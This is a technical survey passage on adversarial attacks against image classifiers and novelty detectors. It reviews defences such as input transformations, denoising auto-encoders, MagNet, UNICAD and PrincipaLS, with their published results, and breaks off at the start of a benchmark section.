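Expectation over transformation (EOT) finds a change to the image that works for most of the defender's random draws, so the attacker need not predict which one the defender will make. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against cropping, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) against colour-depth reduction and JPEG, and both against total-variation minimisation and quilting. The strongest of these defences had kept more than 60% accuracy at a change of 1% of the image's size. Under the new attack, its accuracy fell to zero, and the classifier assigned every attacked image to the wrong class the attacker had chosen.

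Of nine defences that they examined from one 2018 conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks circumvented six of these completely and one partially. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen newer defences and circumvented all of them. The table collects the results for transformations of the input:

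| Defence | Dataset and budget | Accuracy in the earlier test | Accuracy under the stronger attack | Stronger attack by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best transformation of Guo and colleagues | ImageNet, L2 change of 1% | over 60% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, L∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
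| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Mixup inference | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| ME-Net | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 35% | 15% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 50% | 32% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, like the column in a thermometer. Mixup inference blends the input with other images and averages the classifier's predictions. The blending added almost nothing to the 42.5% accuracy that the underlying model had under attack without it. ME-Net drops random pixels and fills them in again, much as total-variation minimisation does.

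Adding a transformation can make a system less accurate under attack. Adversarial training (training a model on attacked images) alone gives the network used in ME-Net more than 40% accuracy under attack, compared with 32% when combined with ME-Net. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the attack used during training was too weak, so the model never learned to resist a strong one. ME-Net's classifier kept about 10% accuracy when they attacked it without the preprocessing, so training on damaged images seems to account for at least part of ME-Net's robustness.

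### How large a change the attacker needs

Median filters do not obstruct the gradient, and an attacker can simply include them in the computation. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, did this for the filters that Xu and colleagues had proposed. For colour-depth reduction, they ran the search on the classifier without the rounding, tested each intermediate image with the rounding, and restarted from random points. They set no budget, so their success rates of 99–100% say little by themselves. The size of the change is more useful:

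| Defence | Average L2 change, MNIST | Average L2 change, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Colour depth (1 bit for MNIST, 3 bits for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median filter (3 × 3 for MNIST, 2 × 2 for CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Check for attacked images with both kinds of filter | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Colour-depth reduction increased the change an attacker needed to make to an image, but median filtering did not. On MNIST, a 5 × 5 median filter halved the change needed, to 0.61.

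He et al. call all these changes small, but that is doubtful for the MNIST digits. A change of 4.76 spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image is 17% of the brightness range per pixel. The CIFAR-10 figure of 0.601 is about 1%, well below the usual visible limit.

Xu and colleagues reran the attack on their own MNIST classifier with a much stricter threshold, and it succeeded on 68% of images instead of 100%. After they cut the changes back to at most 0.3 per pixel, the success rate was 1%. That figure probably overstates the defence's strength, because the optimiser did not search within the limit, where it might have found a different change that succeeded. They did not repeat the test on colour photographs, where the defence looks weaker. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, got past the check on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 by running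 the known attacks at a higher strength, with little visible distortion.

When Xu and colleagues chose the cut-off for reducing pixels to one bit at random, instead of fixing it at 0.5, the success rate of attacks with no limit on perturbation size fell from 68% to 17%. Optimising the attack against three cut-offs at once raised the rate to 46.5%, although many of the resulting images were unrecognisable.

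### What an adaptive test has to include

The argument for adaptive testing is that one working attack is enough to break a defence, so a defender has to show that no attack within the budget works. Nearly all the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had passed a test that their developers described as adaptive, but the developers had often reused an attack that had worked on an older defence.

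ME-Net's developers tested it with too weak an attack. They used BPDA with many restarts, but computed each gradient from a single random draw. Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 draws at every step, and this change alone lowered accuracy from 35% to 15%. They advise testers to attack the complete system, including preprocessing, with an objective that rises only when the attack is getting closer to success. They also recommend moving results from attacks that don't account for the defence to an appendix.

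The choice of objective matters particularly for joint attacks. One of the thirteen defences had a separate detector for each class and rejected an image if the detector for the predicted class gave it a low score. The developers' attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes, which wasted the perturbation budget because only the predicted class's score counted. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A joint attack on a box monitor has the same structure, because the image only has to land in a box belonging to the predicted class.

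Athalye and colleagues list signs that a test has failed to find existing adversarial images:

- a single-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one;
- random sampling finds adversarial images where the gradient attack finds none;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate, or an unlimited one does not bring it to 100%.

Thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed the second sign, because adversarial images made using another model lowered its accuracy to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack lowered it only to 80%.

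Real attackers may not know the defence. After corresponding with quilting's developers, Athalye and colleagues concede that it may be stronger against someone who lacks full details of the process. They still hold that a realistic attacker should at least know the model's structure and how it was trained, and be able to submit images. Figures from tests where the attacker is unaware of the defence describe people who download a standard tool and use it unchanged. They are a poor guide to an attacker with a reason to persist, for whom extra computing time is not much of an obstacle.

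### In front of a novelty detector

None of these experiments placed a transformation in front of a novelty detector and measured false-novelty or false-familiarity attacks on the pair. The adaptive attacks should carry over easily, because the attacker only has to replace the classifier's output with the novelty score S in the PGD formula:

x(k+1) = x(k) + α · d · sign((1/n) · Σ ∇S, evaluated at gᵢ(x(k)))

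The g's are n random draws of the transformation, or a single g if the transformation is fixed. The other symbols mean the same as before. It is unknown how much protection would remain, but the classifier results give little reason to expect much.

Measured losses of accuracy on clean images are harder to apply to novelty detectors, because a transformation also shifts the images' novelty scores. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and blurring raises the score of every known image by 0.10. If 5 known images in 100 scored above 0.50 before and another 15 scored between 0.40 and 0.50, false alarms rise from 5% to 20%. Moving the threshold to 0.60 returns the rate to 5%. But if blurring leaves the scores of novel images unchanged, the detector now accepts every novel image that scores between 0.50 and 0.60, even without an attack.

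The thresholds Xu and colleagues needed for their check suggest how much such shifts could vary. To keep false alarms near 5% on CIFAR-10, they set the threshold at 0.33 for five-bit depth, 1.13 for a 2 × 2 median filter and 1.94 for a 3 × 3 one, out of a maximum of 2. For about one clean image in twenty, therefore, almost all the classifier's probability shifted to other classes after the 3 × 3 filter. If its top probability stayed high, a detector based on that probability would accept the image with a wrong label.

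The effect probably also depends on the kind of detector. A box monitor stores ranges recorded from untransformed training images. Blurring could push many known images out of tight boxes, so engineers would have to record the boxes again from transformed images. For a detector based on reconstruction error, blurring removes detail that the auto-encoder reproduces poorly. The error may then fall for novel images as well as known ones, which would make false familiarity easier to produce. If a novel class differs from a known one mainly in texture, smoothing removes the detail that the detector needs to tell them apart.

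A random transformation has a further weakness wherever people can try again, such as at an entrance. If an intruder's image passes on 5% of random draws, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts. Limiting repeated attempts would help, but it does not stop an attacker who has used EOT to find an image that passes on nearly every draw.

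## Denoising auto-encoders placed before the detector

A denoising auto-encoder takes a corrupted image and estimates the clean version, based on the images it was trained on. Placed before a classifier and a novelty detector, it may remove adversarial changes that a fixed filter leaves in, but it may also make a novel image look like a known class.

### How the network restores an image

The encoder half of an auto-encoder turns an image into a set of numbers, usually fewer than the image has pixels, and the decoder half builds an image of the original size from them. The narrow stage between the two halves, called the bottleneck, limits how much detail can pass through, so the network has to keep the patterns that recur across the training images and drop the rest.

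The bottleneck need not be very narrow. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), an early defence built on auto-encoders, used a network that reduces the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit to 588 numbers. Its network for CIFAR-10 has only three layers and does not shrink the image.

To train a denoising auto-encoder A, engineers corrupt each clean image x, for instance by adding random noise n, and adjust the network to minimise

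L = average of ‖A(x + n) − x‖²

The network receives the corrupted image, but the loss compares its output with the clean one, so merely copying the input gives a poor result. For a corrupted input z, the output with the lowest expected loss is an average of the clean training images xᵢ:

A(z) = Σ wᵢ · xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Each weight wᵢ is the probability that xᵢ was the source of z, and the weights add up to one. This form of the weights applies to Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Training images close to z receive nearly all the weight, so the output moves from z towards the training data.

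An invented example with one-pixel images shows the effect. Half the training images have a brightness of 0.20 and half have 0.80, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10. The best possible denoiser then gives these outputs:

| Input | Where it came from | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | a known image at 0.20 that an attacker brightened | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | an unaltered novel image | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | an unaltered novel image halfway between the known ones | 0.50 |

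In the first row, the denoiser removes the attacker's change. In the second, the same calculation turns a novel image into something close to a known one. In the third, the output is an equal mixture of the two known images, which would look like a blurred double exposure in a full-sized picture.

An ideal denoiser of this kind can return only blends of its training images, whatever it receives. Real networks are not ideal, which can help novelty detection. A network trained on many kinds of photograph learns edges and textures that also occur in unfamiliar objects, so it may clean a novel image without changing the object. A network trained on a few digits learns much less that applies to a letter.

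The type of corruption used in training also matters. An adversarial change can be as small as random noise, but the attacker chooses its direction to do the most damage. Engineers can therefore train the auto-encoder on attacked images instead of noisy ones. *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (2019) trains it in repeated rounds of attack and repair. The paper reports better results against white-box attacks than other purification methods, and the trained auto-encoder also protected classifiers with different architectures.

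### One image's path through the system

Suppose an attacker has altered a handwritten 3 so that a box monitor will reject it. With an auto-encoder in front, the system handles the image in four steps:

1. The auto-encoder receives the altered image and returns a cleaned copy.
2. The classifier assigns the copy to a class, in this case 3.
3. The monitor reads the copy's values in the chosen layer of the classifier.
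4. If the values lie inside one of the boxes for the class 3, the system accepts the label. Otherwise it rejects the image as new.

As with a blur, engineers should record the boxes from training images that have passed through the auto-encoder.

The next table reuses the two tight boxes from the earlier two-neuron example. The first spans 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.5 to 1.0, and the second spans 0.6 to 1.0 and 0.2 to 0.3. The images' values are invented, and the classifier assigns all four images to this class:

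| Image | Values without the auto-encoder | Verdict | Values with the auto-encoder | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, unaltered | (0.15, 0.70) | accept | (0.16, 0.71) | accept |
| Known, altered to look novel | (0.24, 0.72) | reject | (0.18, 0.71) | accept |
| Novel, unaltered | (0.50, 0.25) | reject | (0.61, 0.25) | accept |
| Novel, altered to look familiar | (0.62, 0.25) | accept | (0.64, 0.26) | accept |

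The auto-encoder stops the false-novelty attack but not the false-familiarity attack, and it makes the monitor accept an unaltered novel image. If it had removed only the attacker's change, the last image would have returned to about (0.50, 0.25), and the monitor would have rejected it.

False novelty is probably the easiest of the three attack goals to defend against, because the image belongs to a known class and any move towards that class helps. In a joint attack, the starting image also belongs to a known class, but the auto-encoder has to return it to the right one. If the attacker has already changed a 3 most of the way into an 8, the auto-encoder may complete the change.

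An attacker who knows about the auto-encoder only has to replace the score S(x) with S(A(x)) in the PGD formula, because an auto-encoder, unlike rounding, has a usable gradient. The attacker then looks for a change to the input that still misleads the detector after the auto-encoder has processed it.

### The auto-encoder defence for box monitors

Hajj Ibrahim applied the idea to box monitors in the 2021 thesis that also defined the three attack goals. The thesis abstract announces a defence and an assessment of its performance, and the catalogue entry lists denoising auto-encoders among the keywords. The journal version, *On the security of deep learning novelty detection* (2022), describes auto-encoders as "a plausible defense mechanism" in its abstract and also announces an assessment. Neither abstract gives any results. They leave out:

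- the auto-encoder's architecture and the corruption used to train it;
- the attacks tested and the number of images in each test;
- the success rate for each of the three goals, with and without the auto-encoder;
- the share of clean known images that the defended monitor rejects and the share of clean novel images that it accepts;
- whether the attacker knew about the auto-encoder.

The abstracts are evidence that the researchers tried the defence, but not that it works. *Hack The Box*, a related paper by Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar, tests only undefended monitors and leaves defences to future work.

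The experiments without a defence suggest that a convincing test would need to report results for each solver separately. One solver that Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar used left visible noise, which is the sort of damage that a denoising auto-encoder learns to remove, while the most successful one, SHGO, preserved the shape of the digit. An auto-encoder could do well against the first and badly against the second, and a single average over solvers would not show the difference.

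An adaptive test would be easy to set up with the same tools because SHGO does not need gradients. It submits candidate images and uses the results to choose the next ones. To attack the defended monitor, the tester would pass each candidate through the auto-encoder before the monitor checks it and leave the rest of the search unchanged. The search might take longer or find only larger changes to the image, and either outcome would be worth reporting.

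The test would also need more starting images than the 20 per network used in the undefended experiments. If a defence reduced an attack's success from 20 out of 20 to 12 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate with the defence would still run from about 36% to 81%.

### MagNet and the attack that defeated it

MagNet shows most clearly what happens to an auto-encoder defence once attackers adapt to it. It protects a classifier, but it also contains what is in effect a novelty detector. Meng and Chen argue that classifiers fail on attacked images for two reasons. Some images are unlike anything in the training data, such as a picture with no digit in it given to a digit classifier, and the classifier has no way to reject them. Others are close to the training data, but the classifier has not learned to handle the small difference.

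MagNet uses detectors to reject images far from the training data and a "reformer" to replace each remaining image with an auto-encoder's copy before the classifier labels it. The training loss that Meng and Chen give uses only clean images, which the auto-encoder learns to copy. They expected this to make the defence independent of any particular attack.

For detectors that use reconstruction error, Meng and Chen set the threshold from clean images so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. They recommend measuring the error in both the L1 and L2 norms, because L2 responds more strongly to a few large differences and L1 to many small ones.

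A second kind compares the classifier's probabilities for the image and for its copy, much like the filter check of Xu and colleagues. The comparison fails when the classifier is extremely confident about both. For example, with two classes, raw outputs of 20 and 0 give a top probability of almost 1, and so do outputs of 10 and 0. Meng and Chen therefore divide the raw outputs by a number called the temperature before computing the probabilities. At a temperature of 10, the two top probabilities become 0.88 and 0.73, and the difference is easy to measure.

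The results depended heavily on what the attacker knew. When the attacker was unaware of the defence, MagNet correctly handled more than 99% of attacked images of handwritten digits for nine out of ten attacks. When Meng and Chen ran the Carlini-Wagner attack directly on the reformer, the attack succeeded on every image. They considered full protection against such an attacker unrealistic and proposed hiding part of the defence instead, by training many auto-encoders to differ from one another and picking one at random. They reported 80% accuracy against an attacker who knew everything except the auto-encoders' weights.

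These figures do not translate directly to a novelty detector. Meng and Chen count an attacked image as handled correctly if MagNet either labels it correctly or rejects it. That makes sense when the attacker wants a wrong label, but in a false-novelty attack the attacker wants a rejection. A defence could score 100% under this rule by rejecting every attacked image of a legitimate user.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested the claim about hidden weights. They did not know which auto-encoders the defender had trained, so they trained 32 of their own and looked for one altered image x′ that would work against all of them:

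minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · (sum of classifier terms) + d · (sum of detector terms)

Each classifier term falls as the chosen wrong class pulls ahead of the others, once one of the attacker's auto-encoders has processed the image. Each detector term is the amount by which an error exceeds its threshold, and is zero if the detector accepts the image. The weights c and d balance the three aims. Carlini and Wagner also built in a safety margin by setting their own detectors to reject 1% of clean images, while the real defender's rejected only 0.1%. They then submitted the altered images to a MagNet system with 16 different auto-encoders:

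| Dataset | Defence | Attack success | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | none | 100% | 1.64 |
| Handwritten digits | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

MagNet made the attacker change the digits by 37% more and the CIFAR-10 photographs by 50% more. The CIFAR-10 change is still under 1% of the brightness range per pixel if spread evenly over the image. These joint attacks had to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class while the detectors accepted the image. They are the most direct evidence that an auto-encoder in front of a classifier, combined with a detector based on reconstruction error, does not stop an attacker who plans for both.

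*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) further weakened the case for MagNet. It reports that attacks optimised for the L1 norm could get past MagNet even when the attacker did not know it was there. MagNet still blocked the original Carlini-Wagner attack in that setting, so blocking one defence-unaware attack does not guarantee that it will block others.

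Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a cleaning network trained on images attacked with FGSM. Its developers had claimed that it resisted a wide range of other attacks. An attack that included the cleaning network succeeded on every image, with average changes of 2.17 on digits and 0.72 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.04 and 0.43 without it. Cleaning moved the attacked images further from the originals, from an average distance of 4.3 to 5.8. The network amplified the attacker's changes, and faint lines in the attacked digits became more pronounced after cleaning.

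### UNICAD: denoise only the suspicious images

In *UNICAD*, Lopez Pellicer, Giatgong and colleagues (2024) combine a denoising auto-encoder with a novelty detector and try to tell attacked images from novel ones. They object that most denoisers process every image, which takes computing time and often lowers accuracy on clean images. UNICAD sends only suspicious images to the denoiser.

The system first turns each image into a list of features, using one of two existing networks. VGG-16 gives 4,096 features and DINOv2 gives 1,536. It then compares the image with prototypes, which are representative training images for each class. On average, 0.17% of the training images were enough, or about 85 out of 50,000. The similarity between an image and a prototype falls from 1 towards 0 with their distance:

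similarity = 1 / (1 + distance² / spread²)

The spread describes how widely the data vary. An image as far from the prototype as the spread has a similarity of 0.5. UNICAD finds the nearest prototype and applies this rule:

- if the similarity is at least the usual average minus m standard deviations, accept the image and give it the prototype's class;
- otherwise, denoise the image and measure the similarity again;
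- if the denoised image passes, give it the matching class and report the original as attacked;
- if it fails again, treat it as a new class and store a new prototype.

In an invented example, the average similarity is 0.70, the standard deviation is 0.08 and m = 3, so the cut-off is 0.46. An attacked car scores 0.30 before denoising and 0.60 after, so UNICAD reports an attacked car. An unattacked truck, from a class absent from training, scores 0.35 before and 0.38 after, so UNICAD correctly reports a new class. If denoising had raised the truck's score to 0.50, UNICAD would have wrongly reported an attacked car.

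#### Three losses and two strengths of attack

The denoiser's training loss has three parts, each with its own weight:

L = w₁ · L(pixels) + w₂ · L(structure) + w₃ · L(features)

The pixel loss is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. The structural loss is one minus the structural similarity index, which compares two images' average brightness and contrast and measures how their pixel values vary together. For the feature loss, Lopez Pellicer and colleagues pass both images through VGG-16 or DINOv2 and compute one minus the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors. The feature loss matters because UNICAD's decisions depend on features, and two images with nearly identical pixels can have very different features.

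Lopez Pellicer and colleagues trained the denoiser for 20 rounds on clean CIFAR-10 images and on images attacked with FGSM, at budgets of 0.03 and 0.3. The smaller budget is just under the usual 8/255. The larger lets every pixel change by up to 30% of the brightness range, which is plainly visible. The researchers expected the mixture to help the denoiser generalise to attacks it had not been trained on. The paper does not give the weights of the three losses or the value of m.

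They also state that the denoiser leaves images of unknown classes unchanged, both to the eye and in their features. The loss does not directly reward this, since all the training images belong to known classes. It would have to come from a general ability to remove attacks without altering objects.

#### Results on CIFAR-10

With DINOv2 features, Lopez Pellicer and colleagues report these shares of correctly labelled images:

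| Test images | No defence | Denoiser and classifier only | Full UNICAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.6% | 97.2% | 92.9% |
| FGSM, budget 0.01 | 58.9% | 90.3% | 77.4% |
| FGSM, budget 0.03 | 17.3% | 88.9% | 76.0% |
| FGSM, budget 0.3 | 12.4% | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| PGD, budget 0.01 | 56.8% | 90.6% | 77.8% |
| PGD, budget 0.3 | 0.7% | 92.7% | 82.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.8% | 93.7% | 79.3% |

With VGG-16 features, the full system labelled 80.9% of clean images correctly and between 64.9% and 74.8% of attacked ones. An earlier denoising auto-encoder, DDSA, labelled 81.4% of clean images correctly and between 36.7% and 63.0% of attacked ones. With DINOv2, the denoiser alone lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, so most of the full system's loss comes from other parts, such as classification by prototypes.

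The gains are large, but the paper describes no adaptive attack. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues ran standard attacks and do not mention computing gradients through the denoiser or including the similarity check in the attack's objective. The Carlini-Wagner attack's success against APE-GAN is a strong reason for caution, because APE-GAN was also trained on FGSM images.

The table also shows higher accuracy at a budget of 0.3 than at 0.03, which is suspicious because an attacker with a larger budget can always use a smaller change. Athalye and colleagues treat this kind of pattern as evidence that an attack has failed to find existing adversarial images. The denoiser may have learned to recognise a distinctive pattern in strong FGSM changes, because it was trained on the same method at the same budget. The undefended VGG-16 network's accuracy under PGD also rose with the budget, from 0.05% at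 0.01 to 32% at 0.3. Either the stronger attack was poorly tuned or some of the figures are in the wrong columns.

Another difficulty is that Lopez Pellicer and colleagues calculated the accuracy for attacked images at the second decision, after denoising. An attacked image that looks very similar to a prototype of the wrong class would pass the first check and never reach the denoiser. They do not report what share of attacked images did so. That share is the success rate of the joint attack, and an adaptive attacker would try to raise it.

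The decision rule also limits UNICAD's defence against false familiarity. The system accepts an image if either check finds a match, so it accepts any novel image that passes the first check, whatever the denoiser would have done with it. Adding the denoiser can only increase the set of images that the system accepts. This helps against false-novelty attacks, because the attacker now has to make the image fail both checks.

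#### The test on an unseen class

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues tested novelty detection by leaving trucks out of the training data and then running UNICAD on all 6,000 truck images in CIFAR-10. Without any attack, UNICAD classified 83.4% of them as new with DINOv2 and 62.3% with VGG-16, so it accepted about 1,000 and 2,260 trucks respectively as known objects. The researchers point out that trucks are a hard choice because they resemble cars, but they are also the only novel class tested.

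xClass, an earlier prototype-based detector without a denoiser, also recognised 62.3% of the trucks with VGG-16. If UNICAD's first check gives the same verdicts as xClass, the denoiser did not make a single additional truck look familiar. That would support the claim that it leaves unknown objects alone. There is no such comparison for DINOv2, and the paper does not measure how much the denoiser changed the truck images.

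Lopez Pellicer and colleagues do not report how many clean images of known classes UNICAD mistook for a new class or for attacked images. They also did not attack the truck images, so the experiment does not measure false familiarity.

### When cleaning makes novel images familiar

A denoiser pulls novel images more strongly towards the known classes if it has a narrow bottleneck, or if it was trained with heavy corruption or on a small range of images. A wider network trained with light corruption changes novel images less, but is also likely to leave more of an attack in place. Li, Angelov and Suri (2024), in *Rethinking Self supervised Learning*, note that supervised methods for recovering attacked images often perform much worse when applied to a new domain, and instead train one auto-encoder on clean images and a second on attacked ones. A similar drop in performance is a concern with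 novel classes, although a novel class is a milder change than a new domain.

How far a denoising auto-encoder moves an input towards the training data can also serve as a novelty score, which is the idea behind reconstruction error. *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks* (2017) uses denoising auto-encoders to find the regions where training images are most common and to reject inputs from unknown classes. Computing reconstruction error requires both the original image and the cleaned copy, so a detector that receives only the cleaned copy cannot use it.

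A system could therefore check both the original and the cleaned copy, and accept the image only if both pass. For a fixed threshold, this cannot increase the number of clean novel images accepted, and a false-familiarity attack has to pass two checks instead of one. But a false-novelty attack now needs only one rejection, so the denoiser offers no protection against it. UNICAD's rule has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, so engineers have to choose between the two rules based on which attack they fear more.

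The simplest design, which checks only the cleaned copy, can lower the attack success rate and still make the whole system worse, because it may accept more novel objects that nobody has altered. The numbers in this example are invented. A baggage scanner sends objects it does not recognise to a human inspector. Without a denoiser, it accepts 5% of unaltered novel objects and 90% of those that an attacker has altered to look familiar. With a denoiser, it accepts 20% of unaltered novel objects. It accepts 30% of altered ones if the attacker is unaware of the denoiser, and 80% if the attacker adapts to it.

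The number of novel objects that get through depends on how many of them are attacks. For every 1,000 novel objects, the scanner accepts:

| Altered by an attacker | No denoiser | Denoiser, attacker unaware | Denoiser, attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67 | 202 | 212 |
| 200 | 220 | 220 | 320 |
| 500 | 475 | 250 | 500 |

In the first row, the denoiser cuts successful attacks from 18 to 6, which lowers the attack success rate from 90% to 30%. That rate excludes unaltered novel objects, and the number of those accepted rises from 49 to 196. Counting both, three times as many objects reach the aircraft uninspected.

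The break-even point follows from the two changes in the acceptance rate:

break-even share of attacks = r / (r + f)

If a denoiser raises the acceptance rate of unaltered novel objects by 15 percentage points and lowers that of altered ones by 60, it reduces the total number of novel objects accepted only when more than 20% of novel objects are attacks. If the attacker adapts, the 60-point fall shrinks to 10 points and the break-even share rises to 60%.

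For a baggage scanner, an accepted attack should count for more than an accepted unaltered object, because a deliberately disguised object is more likely to be dangerous than an unfamiliar kitchen gadget. With 20 attacks per 1,000 novel objects, the denoiser stops 12 attacks but lets through 147 more unaltered objects, so it is worth using if an accepted attack does more than about 12 times as much harm as an accepted unaltered object. Against an adaptive attacker, it stops only two attacks and lets through the same 147 objects, so an accepted attack would have to do more than 73 times as much harm.

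## Cleaning the detector's internal representation

A detector based on reconstruction error already contains an auto-encoder, so engineers can correct the latent code that passes from its encoder to its decoder instead of placing a denoising auto-encoder in front of the detector, which has to return a complete image. Lo and colleagues correct the latent code in a defence called PrincipaLS ("principal latent space") and compare it with six other defences. Their tests measure attacks on novelty detection directly, unlike the published tests of filters and of MagNet.

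### What a one-class detector can discard

A one-class detector learns from images of a single known class, such as the digit 8, and should reject everything else. Its internal representation needs only enough information to redraw an 8. If that representation cannot capture the shape of a 3, the decoder copies a 3 badly and the detector rejects it. In a presentation of their work, Lo and colleagues describe poor generalisation as an advantage in this task, and note that ordinary auto-encoders generalise too well and often copy novel images accurately.

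A classifier has to keep the information that separates all its classes. Lo and colleagues tested PrincipaLS in a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. Adversarial training alone gave 83.3% accuracy on clean images and 51.2% under PGD. Adding PrincipaLS at the setting they use for novelty detection reduced these figures to 36.0% and 30.6%. A looser setting, which keeps more of the code, gave 72.7% and 48.3%, both lower than with adversarial training alone.

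### PrincipaLS step by step

The encoder in these tests turns a 32 × 32 pixel image into a 4 × 4 grid. Each location in the grid holds a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which record how strongly various patterns appear there. If the number of patterns doubles at each layer of the encoder, as the description implies, each list has 512 numbers and the whole grid has 8,192.

PrincipaLS reduces this code in two stages and then rebuilds it:

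1. At each location, it subtracts an average list and measures how far the rest extends along one learned direction. This leaves one number per location, or a map of 16 numbers.
2. It subtracts an average map and measures how far the rest extends along each of eight learned maps. This leaves eight numbers.
3. It rebuilds the map from those eight numbers.
4. It rebuilds the list at each location as the average list plus a multiple of the learned direction.

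In symbols, with zᵢ for the list at location i:

aᵢ = (zᵢ − m) · u

bⱼ = (a − M) · wⱼ, for j = 1 to 8

a′ = M + Σ bⱼ · wⱼ

z′ᵢ = m + a′ᵢ · u

Here m is the average list, u the learned direction, M the average map and w₁ to w₈ the learned maps. The dot between two lists means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. The decoder builds a copy of the image from z′, and the detector scores the difference between this copy and the image it received.

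The directions come from principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most. During training, PrincipaLS computes them for each batch of images and blends them into the stored ones:

new value = (1 − η) · old value + η · value from the batch

The rate η starts at 0.1 for the list stage and 0.001 for the map stage. Because the encoder and decoder train at the same time, they adapt to the reduced code. After training, the averages and directions stay fixed, so an attacked image cannot alter them. Lo and colleagues combine this with adversarial training on attacked images of the known class, since no novel images are available in training.

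### A projection with invented numbers

Suppose the code has only two locations, A and B, with two numbers at each. All averages are zero, the learned direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), and the only learned map is w = (0.6, 0.8).

| Image | Code at A | Code at B | Map after the first stage | Rebuilt code at A | Rebuilt code at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, unaltered | (0.18, 0.24) | (0.24, 0.32) | (0.30, 0.40) | (0.18, 0.24) | (0.24, 0.32) |
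| Known, altered | (0.26, 0.18) | (0.27, 0.36) | (0.30, 0.45) | (0.19, 0.26) | (0.26, 0.35) |
| Known, altered along the learned pattern | (0.22, 0.29) | (0.29, 0.38) | (0.36, 0.48) | (0.22, 0.29) | (0.29, 0.38) |
| Novel, unaltered | (0.40, 0.00) | (0.00, 0.10) | (0.24, 0.08) | (0.07, 0.10) | (0.10, 0.13) |

In the second row, the attacker shifts the code by 0.11 in the L2 norm, and only 0.04 of that remains after rebuilding. The change at A disappears in the first stage because it is at right angles to u. In the third row, the attacker shifts the code by 0.10 along the learned pattern, and the whole change survives. The method suits one-class detection because it turns a novel image's code into a faint version of the known pattern, as in the last row. The decoder then produces something like the known class, so the error is large. The same pull towards known classes makes it risky to put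 a denoiser in front of the detector, but it helps here because the detector compares the decoder's output with the image it received.

That comparison also limits the defence, because the attacker's changes to the image x affect the error ‖A(x) − x‖ directly, as well as through the copy A(x). Cleaning between the encoder and the decoder cannot remove the direct effect. Even if the copy did not change, altering each of the 1,024 pixels of a resized digit by 25/255 could shift the error by up to √1024 × 25/255, or about 3.1.

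### SOAP and APAE

Two other defences in the comparison make their corrections by running a small optimisation on every image at test time.

SOAP corrects the input. Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*, designed it for classifiers. They train the network on its main job and on a self-supervised task, meaning one whose correct answers come from the image itself. In one such task, the network receives an image turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and has to name the angle. An attack that disturbs the network's internal values usually makes it worse at this second task too. SOAP therefore adjusts the pixels to make the task's loss L smaller, which amounts to running PGD in reverse:

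δ ← δ − γ · sign(∇L(x + δ)), with every entry of δ kept between −ε′ and +ε′

δ is the correction, γ is the step size, and ε′ is the defender's budget. The defender does not know the attacker's budget, so Shi and colleagues try several values of ε′ on each image and take the smallest one that minimises the loss. They found that the loss usually stops falling when ε′ is slightly above the attacker's budget. They also report that SOAP resists an attack aimed at both tasks at once.

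The budget gives SOAP an advantage over a denoising auto-encoder in novelty detection, because a correction of a few per cent per pixel cannot turn a 3 into an 8. Shi and colleagues point out, however, that the rotation task cannot work on images that look the same when turned. A 0 or an 8 looks much the same upside down, and a photograph of leather or carpet has no right way up. Lo and colleagues used the rotation version of SOAP on all their datasets.

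APAE corrects the code. Starting from the encoder's output, it searches for a nearby code that the decoder turns into a better copy of the image:

minimise ‖Dec(z) − x‖ over z

APAE searches for a code that the decoder can turn into a closer reconstruction of the image, and it also reweights the parts of the reconstruction error. If an attacker has pushed a known image to a code that decodes badly, the search can find a better code and bring the error down again. But the search also lowers the error of novel images. Suppose an attack leaves a known image with an error of 0.40 and a novel one with 0.35, and the search reduces both errors by 0.15. The known image still has the higher error, so the detector still ranks the pair wrongly.

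### The benchmark

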